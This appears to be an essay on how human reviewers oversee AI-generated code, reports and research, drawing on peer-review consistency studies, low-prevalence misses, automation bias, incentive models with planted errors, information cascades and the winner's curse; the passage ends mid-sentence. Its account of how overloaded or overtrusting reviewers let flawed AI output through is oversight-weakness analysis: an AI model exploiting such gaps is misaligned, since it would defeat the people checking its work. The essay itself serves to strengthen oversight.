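Scientific papers make it easier to check gatekeepers' decisions, because other journals publish many of the rejected ones. Siler, Lee and Bero (2015), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, followed 1,008 manuscripts sent to *Annals of Internal Medicine*, *The BMJ* and *The Lancet* in 2003 and 2004, and counted each one's later citations. Manuscripts that editors rejected without consulting reviewers received fewer citations than those rejected after review. Manuscripts with lower reviewer scores also received fewer citations than those with higher scores. Editors and reviewers could therefore tell good papers from bad to some degree.

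But the three journals rejected all 14 of the papers that later became the most cited, 12 of them at the desk. Journals that accepted, say, 7% of manuscripts at random would also have missed all 14 more than a third of the time, so the rejections don't show that the editors did worse than chance. *Many top-cited papers initially rejected by good journals* (Legally Sociable, 2014) quotes a *Nature* report that 772 of the manuscripts were desk-rejected by at least one journal. By chance, about 11 of the top 14 would fall in that group. The editors did better than chance on the manuscripts as a whole, but there is no sign that they did so on the exceptional ones, though 14 papers provide only thin evidence.

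*The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* found that rejected papers received, on average, only 40.3% as many citations as the median paper in the journal that eventually published them. But in tests described in *Checkability and the Editorial Gate*, several editors of one journal independently screened the same submissions and agreed only modestly, mainly because they differed over novelty, fit and likely interest.

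### Two committees for the same papers

NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that is the source of Leike's figure of 77% agreement, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment in 2014 as the conference's chairs, and revisited it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated it in 2021 and compared the results in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

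| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged by both committees | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

In both years, a different committee would have replaced about half of the accepted papers. The 2014 figure is uncertain because it rests on only about 40 acceptances per committee. The 2021 disagreement rate is slightly too low because it counts the committees as agreeing on 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews. Without those, the committees disagreed on 26.6% of the remaining papers.

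Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the senior reviewers of disputed papers why the two committees had disagreed. In 48% of the responses, the reviewers described the paper as borderline. More worryingly, one committee had sometimes found an incorrect proof or closely related earlier work that the other had missed. One committee also flagged 23 papers for ethical concerns and the other flagged 22, with only three papers in common, so reviewers told to watch for a rare and loosely defined problem mostly noticed it in different papers.

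Cortes and Lawrence trace the inconsistency to differences of opinion. They modelled the score that reviewer j gave paper i as

y = f + b + ε,

where f is the part of the judgement that all reviewers share, b is how generous reviewer j is in general, and ε is that reviewer's own opinion of this paper. Once they had removed b, the shared part and the personal part varied by almost the same amount (variances of 1.28 and 1.27). So about half of what distinguishes one adjusted score from another is one person's view. Adding reviewers to each paper helps, but each extra reviewer helps less.

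Reviewers may disagree less about patches than about NeurIPS papers. NeurIPS reviewers judge novelty and importance, on which experts legitimately differ, while there is less to dispute about a patch that breaks the build. I expect disagreement to be closer to the NeurIPS level on questions such as whether a design is sound or a research result matters.

### Weak work and strong work

In 2021 the second committee upheld 85% of rejections but only 49% of acceptances. Most of that difference comes from the low acceptance rate, since committees deciding at random would have upheld 77% of rejections and 23% of acceptances. Relative to chance, the two kinds of decision were equally and modestly reliable, each closing about a third of the gap between random and perfect agreement.

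The committees' choices of papers for talks and other special attention are better evidence that strong work is hard to rank. One committee chose 29 papers and the other 25, with only three in common. Disagreement over these top papers was only 8% lower than random decisions would produce, compared with 35% lower for ordinary acceptance.

Cortes and Lawrence also found no significant correlation between reviewers' scores and later citations among the 414 papers accepted in 2014 (0.05, with a standard error of 0.05). Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was weak but real, at 0.22. The most cited rejected paper has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

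Part of this contrast is a statistical effect. Accepted papers all have high scores, and a correlation shrinks when one of the quantities varies little. Suppose scores and citations followed bell curves with an overall correlation of 0.3. If the top quarter by score were accepted, the correlation would be about 0.22 among the rejected papers and 0.15 among the accepted ones. The measured correlation among accepted papers, 0.05, is only about two standard errors below 0.15. Reviewers may be somewhat worse at judging strong papers, or the strong papers may be too close in quality for such noisy scores to separate.

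Citations are also a flawed measure of quality. They favour large and fashionable fields, and they miss a paper's use in industry or policy. Publication in a famous journal brings readers, so acceptance can itself produce some of the citations that later make it look correct. NeurIPS also did not ask reviewers to predict citations when they scored quality, and a careful paper that settles a minor question deserves a good score but may get few citations. Reviewers were asked about likely impact separately, and those answers did correlate with the citations of accepted papers, though only at 0.16.

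For oversight, the ability to reject weak work matters more than the ability to identify the best. A team reviewing AI-written patches mainly needs to keep out the defective ones, and it loses little if it confuses a good patch with a slightly better one. But someone searching thousands of AI-generated research ideas for the most important one has to identify the best, and the evidence is poorest for that kind of judgement.

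### What happens when reviewers have less time?

NeurIPS submissions grew more than fivefold between the two experiments, and decisions became no more arbitrary. But the conference recruited reviewers at the same pace, with about nine for every ten papers in both years. The comparison shows that a review system can grow without losing consistency, but not whether it stays consistent when each reviewer has more to do.

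Patent offices provide more direct evidence. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours for each application. After promotion they searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less often valid. Lack of time made the examiners more lenient, whereas magazine editors with too many stories reject more of them unread. A plausible reason is that both make whichever decision takes less work. An editor can reject a story with a form letter, but an examiner has to justify a refusal. Approving an AI-written patch or report is usually easier than explaining what is wrong with it, so overloaded reviewers of AI output probably behave more like the examiners.

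### When faults become rare

The formula for the predictive value of a pass uses fixed error rates for the checker, but people's error rates change with the base rate. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* summarises the best-known experiments, in which Wolfe and colleagues had people search displays for a target. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

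For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening over nine months. Even with these additions, only about 1% of cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a single session, in which half had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those cancers were visible to a radiologist who expected them. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in other ways, since the radiologists knew that the second session was a study.

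People seem to see rare targets about as well as common ones but to demand more evidence before reporting them. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, say earlier research consistently found this, along with a tendency to stop searching sooner. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute missed targets more to lapses of attention.

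The effect reduces the benefit of more reliable AI but does not cancel it. At Wolfe's miss rates, a reviewer of 1,000 AI-written patches would miss 35 faults if 500 patches were faulty and three if ten were. A fiftyfold drop in faulty patches would therefore reduce missed faults only about twelvefold.

We don't know how far these numbers apply to code or research. Finding a shape in a picture takes seconds, while finding a flaw in a program can take an hour of reasoning. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on road hazards and blood cells in which the effect appeared only when people learned after each answer whether they were right. Software reviewers rarely find out that quickly, which might protect them from the effect. But radiologists rarely do either, and they still missed more cancers in the clinic.

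The findings transfer even less well to slush readers, for whom the rare item is a good story. Judging quality is more like categorising than finding a hidden object. In categorisation experiments without feedback, people often widen a category when its members are rare. A reader who has read only bad stories all week might accept a mediocre one.

### Trusting the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can occur even when faults are common, because it comes from trust in the machine. In an essay on AI in organisations, Fahn and Li point to evidence that people scrutinise work less once an algorithm has checked it. Some reduction is sensible, since a second check finds less when the first one is good. It becomes a bias when people reduce their checking more than the machine's accuracy justifies.

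Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 80% of faults, an automated checker catches 60%, and their mistakes are independent. If the reviewer works as hard as before, together they catch 92%. But if the reviewer relaxes and catches only 40%, together they catch 76%, less than the reviewer caught alone. In this example, adding the checker lowers the share of faults caught whenever the reviewer's own rate falls below 50%.

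*Flow-by-Flow* reports that explaining a machine's output to the reviewer has often failed to reduce automation bias, and that people tend to judge text true when it is easy to read. Language models write fluently whether or not they are right, so this tendency probably affects reviews of AI-written reports more than it affects the use of instruments and alarms, the subject of much of the older automation research. Its effect on code review is less certain, because a reviewer can run the code.

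### The price of vigilance

Reviewers who can stay alert still need a reason to do so. Bastani and Cachon (2025), at the Wharton School, showed that giving them one becomes more expensive as AI improves, a problem they call the human-AI contracting paradox.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, set out a general version. An AI system gets a task wrong with probability p, and a person who may or may not check it submits the final answer. The employer can't see how hard the person works, so it pays according to whether the answer is correct. In a simple case, careful checking catches every error and costs the reviewer effort worth c, while the employer pays R for each correct answer. A reviewer who checks earns R − c. One who approves everything unread earns R(1 − p) on average. Checking is worthwhile only if

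R ≥ c/p.

If c is $2, the employer must pay $20 per answer when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, $200 when it is wrong 1% of the time, and $2,000 when it is wrong 0.1% of the time. The reviewer earns nearly all of this money on answers that the AI got right.

Paying only for a random sample of checked answers doesn't solve the problem, and neither does paying for agreement between reviewers. Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment rule based only on accuracy, the pay needed to sustain effort grows without limit as the error rate p approaches zero. For more complicated rules, they prove only a much slower rise. If the reviewer is indifferent to risk, the minimum pay they prove is needed grows with the logarithm of 1/p, so it triples rather than rising a hundredfold as the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%.

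Their solution is to insert known errors into a fraction of the tasks and pay reviewers a bonus for catching them. The reward for looking then depends on how many errors the employer plants rather than how many the AI makes. Planting errors would also make them more common, which might reduce the low-prevalence effect. Both benefits depend on reviewers being unable to recognise the planted errors.

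These are theoretical results about people who care only about pay and effort. A volunteer who maintains a program has other reasons to read a patch carefully, including having to deal later with any bug they miss. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* argues that professional norms alone are not enough when AI rarely fails, but this is an untested assumption of the model. The model fits best where a firm hires people to approve large amounts of work they have no other stake in. Such a firm might reasonably accept occasional failures, or even choose a less reliable system that keeps its reviewers engaged. Accepting failures makes sense when each one does little damage, but not when a single error could be catastrophic.

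### People who check AI output at work

In *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, Tate and Yang draw on a panel discussion with people from industry to describe similar pressures in workplaces in 2026. An employee using AI can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, even on an unfamiliar subject, and an expert then spends hours correcting it. Tate and Yang say that creators once did about 80% of the work on an advanced draft and reviewers 20%, but that these shares have reversed.

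Despite the reversal, each report may take no more of a reviewer's time than before. If a report used to take 100 hours in total and now takes 25, the reviewer's share is 20 hours in both cases. The pressure could come entirely from the larger number of reports. Reviewers told the panel that they sometimes "let it go" because they can't keep up. Tate and Yang also heard of burnout and high turnover among experts, whose junior replacements may approve AI-written work more readily. A panel discussion can't show how common these problems are, but this one suggests that overloaded reviewers may quit, which the payment models leave out.

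Fahn and Li document a case of poor checking in which Deloitte Australia agreed in October 2025 to refund part of its fee for a 237-page government report. The report contained apparent AI-generated errors, including citations of papers that do not exist. Looking up a cited paper takes a few minutes and requires no special expertise. Fahn and Li argue that firms reward people for the documents they produce, while careful checking is slow and largely invisible to those who decide on promotions.

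## Do other people's ratings help reviewers or mislead them?

Reviewers who can't read everything often choose what to read based on earlier opinions. Listeners look at download counts, shoppers at star ratings, and a maintainer may start with the bug reports a colleague has marked as serious. This is often sensible. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* gives the example of a visitor to an unfamiliar city who picks a busy restaurant, assuming the people waiting outside know more about the local food. Similarly, *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality* explains that websites rank items by popularity in the hope that good items will become popular early and then be easier to find.

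Ratings are less informative when raters copy each other. A song's thousand downloads reflect a thousand opinions if each person compared several songs before choosing it, but they may reflect only the opinions of the first dozen if most people took whatever was already at the top of the list. Reviewers are herding when they follow earlier verdicts instead of their own evidence.

### How rational reviewers can all be wrong

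Herding can happen even among people who reason perfectly and care only about being right, as Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*.

Suppose reviewers decide in turn whether to accept a paper that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each reads it and forms an impression that is correct with probability p greater than one half. Each sees the earlier verdicts but not the impressions behind them.

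The first reviewer follows their own impression, so the second can infer it from the verdict. If the second reviewer has the same impression, they give the same verdict. If not, the two impressions cancel out and the second reviewer chooses a verdict at random.

If the first two verdicts differ, they cancel out too, and the third reviewer is in the same position as the first. But if both reviewers accepted, the third should accept even with a bad impression of the paper. With p = 0.7, a paper with two acceptances is 75% likely to be good, and the third reviewer's bad impression lowers this only to 57%.

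The fourth reviewer knows that the third would have accepted regardless of their own evidence, and so learns nothing from that verdict. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third and also accepts, as does everyone after them. This is an information cascade, in which each newcomer rationally ignores their private evidence and copies earlier choices. Two rejections at the start likewise produce a cascade of rejections.

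To find how often the cascade is correct, suppose the paper is good. Both of the first two reviewers accept it if both have good impressions (probability p²), or if the first has a good impression, the second a bad one, and the coin favours acceptance (probability p(1 − p)/2). These add up to p(p + 1)/2. The two reviewers split with probability p(1 − p), in which case the process starts again with the next pair. Dividing the first figure by the probability that a pair doesn't split gives the chance of ending in a correct cascade:

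p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²)).

The answer is the same for a bad paper. The table compares it with majority votes among reviewers who can't see each other's verdicts.

| Accuracy of one reviewer | Correct cascade | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 63% | 65% | 75% |
| 70% | 75% | 78% | 92% |
| 80% | 86% | 90% | 99% |
| 90% | 94% | 97% | over 99.9% |

In this model, a cascade is less reliable than three independent votes, however many people join it. When reviewers' accuracy is p = 0.7, a paper with two hundred acceptances in a row is no more likely to be good than a paper with two. Cascades also start quickly at this accuracy, with 79% of papers in one after two reviewers and more than 99.9% after ten.

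A reviewer who copies has a 75% chance of being right, compared with 70% alone, but later reviewers never learn what the copier thought of the paper. When a second reviewer's impression conflicts with the first reviewer's verdict, either is equally likely to be right. The second reviewer therefore loses nothing by following their own impression instead of tossing a coin, and doing so helps later reviewers. If everyone did this, two matching verdicts at the start would always reflect two matching impressions, and the chance of a correct cascade would be p²/(p² + (1 − p)²), or 84% at p = 0.7.

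The order of reviewers matters too. If the most accurate reviewer goes first, the second has reason to defer, and every later verdict repeats the first reviewer's impression. Everyone from the third reviewer on would be better off if the first were slightly less accurate than the others, because the second would then use their own judgement. People could defer in the same way to an automated reviewer that comments on a patch before they do. If they correctly believe it is even slightly more accurate than they are, each does best by following it, and their approvals add no information.

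### What can break a cascade

A cascade rests on so little evidence that a little more can overturn it. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that one piece of public evidence can make reviewers use their own judgement again, even if that evidence is slightly less reliable than a single reviewer's impression. They calculate that, with p = 0.75 and no public evidence, the chance of being in a correct cascade by the thousandth person is 81%. It rises to 86% if one piece of public evidence appears per thousand people on average, and to 98% if ten do.

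Public evidence about a patch might be a failed test or a crash that a user reports. Software gets a fair amount of such evidence, so a mistaken consensus about whether a program runs shouldn't last long. Evidence about whether a design is sound or a research direction is promising arrives slowly, so a mistaken consensus on those questions could last for years.

Two features of the model make cascades more likely than they are in most real reviewing. First, its reviewers see only earlier verdicts. If they could also see the evidence behind each one, contrary impressions would accumulate until they outweighed an early mistake. Second, they have only two choices. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a 1991 result by Lee that people generally converge on the right answer when they can choose from a continuous range, since a lukewarm acceptance then looks different from an enthusiastic one. Written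 reviews and numerical scores should therefore both help prevent cascades.

Hiding earlier verdicts removes the problem. Bikhchandani and colleagues use their own paper as an example. A referee who learns that another journal has rejected it should lean toward rejection, and one who knows of two rejections should lean further. Only rejections can cascade this way, because the first acceptance ends the process. Journals usually don't know about earlier rejections, which probably helped the 14 highly cited papers that three leading medical journals turned down.

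Three decades later, in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2024) reviewed the research that followed and concluded that watching others can pool information efficiently, lead people into error, or stop them learning altogether. Finding out which of these happens in practice requires experiments.

### The same songs in separate worlds

A real market runs only once, so nobody can tell whether a hit would have succeeded anyway. To get around this, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran many copies of a small market in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. Their website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 participants, mostly young Americans. Participants could play any song, rate it and then download it.

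Each participant took part in one of two successive experiments. In each experiment, about 1,400 people were in an independent group that saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest were assigned to one of eight separate worlds of about 700 people, where they also saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. The songs appeared in random order in the first experiment, but in the second, each of the eight worlds sorted them by popularity, which made the download counts harder to ignore.

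The figures below come from *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009). The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 if every song has the same share of downloads to nearly 1 if one song has them all.

| | Random order | Sorted by popularity |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient, independent group | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Gini coefficient, eight worlds | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |
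| Chance of playing the most popular song | about 20% | almost 50% |
| Chance of playing a song of middling popularity | about 7% | about 5% |

Visible counts made popular songs more popular and unpopular songs less popular, and made success harder to predict. In both experiments, a song's share of downloads differed more between two worlds than between two random halves of the independent group. The difference between the halves shows how much two groups of 700 people vary by chance. Sorting the songs appeared to raise unpredictability by a further 50%, though this increase was not quite statistically significant.

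Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity in the independent group. The best songs by this measure rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. According to Princeton University's *Web of possibilities* (2008), one song came first in one world and 40th in another. In the second experiment, Salganik and Watts found that knowing each song's exact popularity in the independent group reduced the error in predicting a world's market shares by only 16%, compared with guessing that every song would get an equal share.

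The measure of quality is imprecise because the independent group in the first experiment downloaded each song only about 33 times on average. Some of the apparent mismatch between quality and success is due to chance. Liking a song is also a matter of taste, and no later discovery can show that a listener was wrong, so Music Lab is a better guide to judgements of interest and importance than to judgements of whether a proof or a patch is correct.

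### Ratings decide what people examine

Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, reanalysed the data and found that the download counts affected which songs people played. The counts did not affect whether people downloaded a song after playing it, which suggests they did not change what people thought of it.

Participants apparently made up their own minds about the songs they heard, which is encouraging, but this couldn't help the songs they never played. The median participant listened to only one of the 48 songs, so most of the selection happened before any listening. Reviewers facing a long queue are in a similar position. Even if earlier ratings have no effect on their verdicts, those ratings can determine which patches or papers get reviewed at all.

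Early luck may matter less when people listen to more songs. In a third experiment, Salganik and Watts recruited 2,930 older and more international participants, who played about seven songs each, twice as many as before, in the two worlds with visible counts. Inequality was about as high as in the second experiment, but outcomes seemed more predictable, and popularity in the independent group now reduced the forecasting error by 38%. Salganik and Watts suspect that the extra listening kept appealing songs from being overlooked. This evidence is suggestive at best, because there were only two such worlds and the audience was different.

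If they are right, luck should matter more when there are many more candidates, because each reviewer examines a smaller share of the pool. Salganik and colleagues similarly expected that a longer list of songs would have produced more inequality and unpredictability. They chose 48 songs because no more would fit legibly on a screen.

### False ratings

The original experiments showed participants accurate download counts. Salganik and Watts tested false ones in a study of 12,207 participants, published in 2008 as *Leading the Herd Astray*. They inverted the popularity ranking, so that new participants saw the least popular songs as the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs eventually recovered. The inversion also weakened the link between a song's appeal and its popularity, and people downloaded fewer songs overall.

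The last result suggests that people didn't simply follow the ranking. They tried songs that looked popular, liked them less, and downloaded fewer. A good song could recover as long as some people still played it, which is much more likely on a list of 48 than in a queue of thousands.

A much smaller falsehood, a single fake vote, can also have a lasting effect. *Social influence bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) describes an experiment on a news site where readers vote comments up or down. Over five months, the researchers randomly gave each of 101,281 new comments a fake upvote, a fake downvote or no vote. MIT News reports that the next person to see a comment with a fake upvote was 32% more likely to vote for it than for an untreated comment. These comments ended up with average ratings 25% higher. The whole increase was a mistake, because the fake votes were random and contained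 no information about the comments.

Fake downvotes had no such lasting effect. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* explains that they attracted some further downvotes but even more upvotes. The comments finished slightly above the untreated ones, though the difference was not statistically significant. Readers seem to have corrected unfair criticism but left unfair praise alone.

For oversight, the opposite pattern would be safer, because wrongly rejecting a good patch causes some delay, while wrongly approving a bad one may put it in the product. But code reviewers may not respond to ratings as the site's readers did. Those readers tended to upvote anyway, and Duncan Watts, one of the Music Lab researchers, asked whether the result was specific to the site. Upvotes also led to herding only on some subjects: politics, business, and culture and society, but not economics, information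 technology, general news or light entertainment. The economist Matthew Jackson suggested that subjectivity or emotion might explain the difference, but the experiment didn't settle this.

### Would the winner win again?

Salganik and Watts report a correlation of 0.93 between the song rankings in their first two experiments. From this, a commenter on the forum LessWrong concludes that the most popular of a million songs in our world would rank only about 35,000th in a parallel world.

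The calculation starts at the top of the ranking and moves down 35,000 places, which is 7% of the 500,000 places between the top and the middle. This treats ranks as if they were equally spaced scores. Scores usually bunch together in the middle and spread out at the top, so the first of a million items scores far above the 35,000th and can lose much of its lead while falling only a few places.

A more usual assumption is that popularity in the two worlds follows a bivariate normal distribution. Each world's scores then form a bell curve, and an item's score in one world predicts its score in the other, with some random error. The highest of a million such scores is about 4.86 standard deviations above the average. With a correlation of 0.93, the same item's expected score in the other world is 0.93 × 4.86, or about 4.52. The random error has a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.93²), or about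 0.37. With N items, a top score of z and a correlation of ρ, the item's expected place is approximately

N × Φ(−ρz / √(2 − ρ²)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For a million items and a correlation of 0.93, the answer is about 11th.

Salganik and Watts also report a correlation of 0.52 between their second and third experiments, whose participants had different tastes. At that correlation, the normal model gives an expected place of about 27,000th, while the comment's method gives 240,000th. A few very unlucky outcomes make both of the normal model's average places worse than the medians, which are about 4th and 6,000th.

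The answer depends heavily on the assumed distribution, because we can infer little about the very top of a ranking from a correlation across the whole ranking alone. Suppose that 93% of items kept the same place in both worlds and the other 7% landed at random. The correlation would again be about 0.93, and the leader's average place would be about 35,000th, as the comment says, but the leader would still come first 93% of the time.

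The 0.93 figure has a more serious problem, which affects both the comment's calculation and the normal one. Salganik and Watts averaged each song's rank over the eight worlds of each experiment and then compared the averages, rather than comparing one world with another. As they point out, averaging removes much of the luck.

We can roughly estimate how well single worlds agree. If every world were an equally noisy measure of the same underlying appeal, and single worlds had a correlation of r, averages over eight worlds would have a correlation of 8r/(1 + 7r). This equals 0.93 when r is about 0.62. The normal model then puts the leader of a million items at about 8,500th in another world. The true figure could be quite different, since the two experiments weren't equally noisy and the estimate extrapolates from 48 songs.

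The comment's arithmetic is therefore unreliable, but its scepticism about winners is reasonable. An item in 8,500th place out of a million is still in the top 1%. If Music Lab's results carry over to AI-generated research ideas, popularity would be a decent way to shortlist them but a poor way to find the best one.

### A trial that found no herding

Expert reviewers may be harder to sway than people choosing songs. At ICML 2020, a leading machine-learning conference, reviewers wrote independent reviews, then read each other's reviews and the author's reply, and discussed the paper online. In *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020) tested whether the first person to speak in that discussion influenced the decision.

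Stelmakh and colleagues chose 1,544 papers that looked borderline and on which reviewers disagreed. For 755 of these papers, chosen at random, they asked the most favourable reviewer to open the discussion and later asked the least favourable to contribute. For the other 789, they reversed the order. Asking both reviewers in each case kept the mix of participants similar, so that only the order differed. The reviewers did not know about the experiment.

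Not everyone complied with the requests, but enough did to make the two groups differ. The most favourable reviewer opened 53% of discussions in the first group and 9% in the second. The reviewers who opened discussions had initially given the papers an average score of 4.03 on a six-point scale in the first group and 2.76 in the second.

If reviewers tended to follow the first speaker, the conference should have accepted more papers from the first group. It accepted 21% of them, compared with 25% from the second group, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.122). The 95% confidence interval runs from eight percentage points lower for the first group to one point higher, so any advantage from a favourable opening was probably very small. Average scores after the discussion barely changed in either group.

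Earlier laboratory studies found that the first proposal in a discussion often predicted the group's decision. But in several of them the first speakers had volunteered, and volunteers may be more assertive, which could explain part of their influence. Stelmakh and colleagues cite one experiment in which randomly chosen first speakers had much less influence than volunteers.

Reviewers' scores in the trial moved toward the average of the initial reviews, and the spread of scores on each paper shrank by about a fifth, regardless of who spoke first. That could mean they corrected each other's mistakes, or just that they compromised. Stelmakh and colleagues cite a study of hospital care in which discussion made the two reviewers in a pair agree more with each other, but not with other pairs who had discussed the same cases. If discussion had brought the reviewers closer to the truth, the pairs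 should also have moved closer to one another.

### When herding is likely

The ICML reviewers had read the paper and committed to a written opinion before they saw anyone else's, whereas Music Lab's participants saw the counts before they had heard any songs. The best evidence about herding therefore concerns the effect of seeing earlier ratings before forming a view. Music Lab and the news-site experiment both randomised what people saw, and visible ratings changed behaviour in both.

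The cascade model's other condition is that people judge in sequence, because people who all judge at once have nobody to copy. Time pressure should make wrong cascades more common, since a reviewer who has barely looked at a candidate has little evidence of their own to set against earlier verdicts, which corresponds to a lower p in the model. The direct evidence on time pressure is weaker and comes mainly from the third Music Lab experiment.

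Code review can easily meet all three conditions. Reviewers can often see who has already approved a pull request and what an automated reviewer wrote, and they have less time for each pull request as AI increases the number submitted. A project could hide earlier verdicts until each reviewer has recorded their own. Conference peer review already works roughly this way, but reviewers who start from an AI-written assessment of the paper lose some of that independence. If several reviewers start from the same assessment, their reviews may agree even though none of them has seen another's.

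## Why is the top-scoring candidate worse than its score?

Suppose a reviewer who hasn't seen anyone else's verdict scores a hundred AI-written research proposals, some too generously and some too harshly, with errors that average zero. The top score will still usually be too high, an effect called the winner's curse. The proposal that comes first usually does so partly because it is good and partly because the reviewer scored it too generously.

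The name comes from auctions in which bidders compete for the same item without knowing exactly what it is worth. The bidder who overestimates its value the most tends to win. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a 1969 sale of Alaskan oil leases in which the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. That gap doesn't prove that the winners overpaid. Classroom auctions give clearer evidence because the experimenter knows the true value. The average winning bid for a jar worth $8.00 was $10.01. Groups of six or seven bidders lost money, while groups of three or four made a profit, presumably because the highest of seven guesses tends to be further above the true value than the highest of three.

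### The size of the gap

Let a candidate's score be its quality plus an independent error. Both follow bell curves centred on zero, quality with a variance of 1 and the error with a variance of v, so the scores have a variance of 1 + v. Let M be the expected maximum of n draws from a standard bell curve, which is about 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The winner's score is on average M standard deviations above the mean, so its expected score is

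M√(1 + v).

Quality accounts for only one part in 1 + v of the variance in scores. A candidate with a score of s therefore has an expected quality of s/(1 + v), and the winner's expected quality is

M/√(1 + v).

With 100 candidates and v = 1, the winner has an expected score of 3.55 and an expected quality of 1.77, so half of its expected score is luck. The best of the hundred has an expected quality of 2.51, so the reviewer also loses an average of 0.73 by not always picking that candidate. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, treats overrating the chosen option and failing to choose the best one as separate problems.

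In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) applied the same algebra to AI systems that rewrite their own instructions. They found that with 16 test questions, at most about half of the winning rewrite's lead over the average rewrite was real.

Despite the curse, extra candidates still help if the reviewer reads them just as carefully. Going from 100 proposals to 1,000 then raises the winner's expected quality from 1.77 to 2.29, although its expected score rises more, from 3.55 to 4.58. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this case benign. The score becomes less useful for ranking the very top candidates, but choosing by score keeps raising quality.

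### What a corrected score can change

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the problem for managers who estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. If three options are equally good and the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1, the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. With 30 options, the average shortfall is about 2.

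The curse is weaker when one option really is better. The figures below are for three options whose true values are evenly spaced, with the spacing measured in standard deviations of the error. They come from the correction Smith and Winkler published in 2007, after a reader noticed a mistake in their simulation. Their original figure for the disappointment at a spacing of 1 was only 0.22.

| Spacing between options | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best |
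|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

Smith and Winkler correct for this by combining each estimate with what the manager already knew about options of that kind. In the model above, this means dividing every score by 1 + v, which shrinks it toward the average. The winner's score falls from 3.55 to 1.77, which matches its true value on average.

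If all the errors are equally large, this divides every score by the same number, so the ranking doesn't change. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, the problem is that the estimate of the decision's value is too optimistic, not that the decision is bad.

An optimistic estimate still matters when a reviewer has to decide whether the winner is good enough to use. If a project needs a quality of at least 2, the winner's raw score of 3.55 is high enough, but its corrected score is not. The minimum score a reviewer should require also depends on how bad the average candidate is. Suppose the scores measure how much each patch improves a program, and the average patch makes it worse by 1. Under a standard rule that Hu and Tang apply, the reviewer should then accept the top patch only if its score exceeds v. Cutting the reading time to a quarter raises v, and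 therefore the score a patch must exceed, from 1 to 4.

Shrinking scores toward the mean can change which candidate ranks first when some scores are more reliable than others. A carefully read report with a score of 2.0 and an error variance of 0.25 has an expected quality of 1.6. A skimmed report with a score of 2.5 and an error variance of 1 has an expected quality of 1.25, so the reviewer should prefer the first.

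A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of coins. One box is accurately labeled as holding 50 coins. The other nine hold 45 each, but their labels are unreliable, and the highest is 60. Choosing the box with the highest label therefore yields 45 coins instead of 50. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) apply a related idea to language models by lowering the scores of answers that look unfamiliar.

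Other commenters on the same post object that the remedy requires knowing how good the options typically are and how large the errors are. A journal could estimate both from years of records, but a team that has just switched to a new AI model has less relevant data because its records describe the old model's output.

### A fixed amount of reading

So far each candidate has received the same amount of reading however many there were. That is rarely possible when AI output multiplies and the reviewers stay the same. Suppose instead that the reviewers have 100 hours in total, and that an hour spent on one candidate gives its score an error variance of 1. Two hours halve the variance and half an hour doubles it. If they divide the time evenly among n candidates, v = n/100 and the winner's expected quality is

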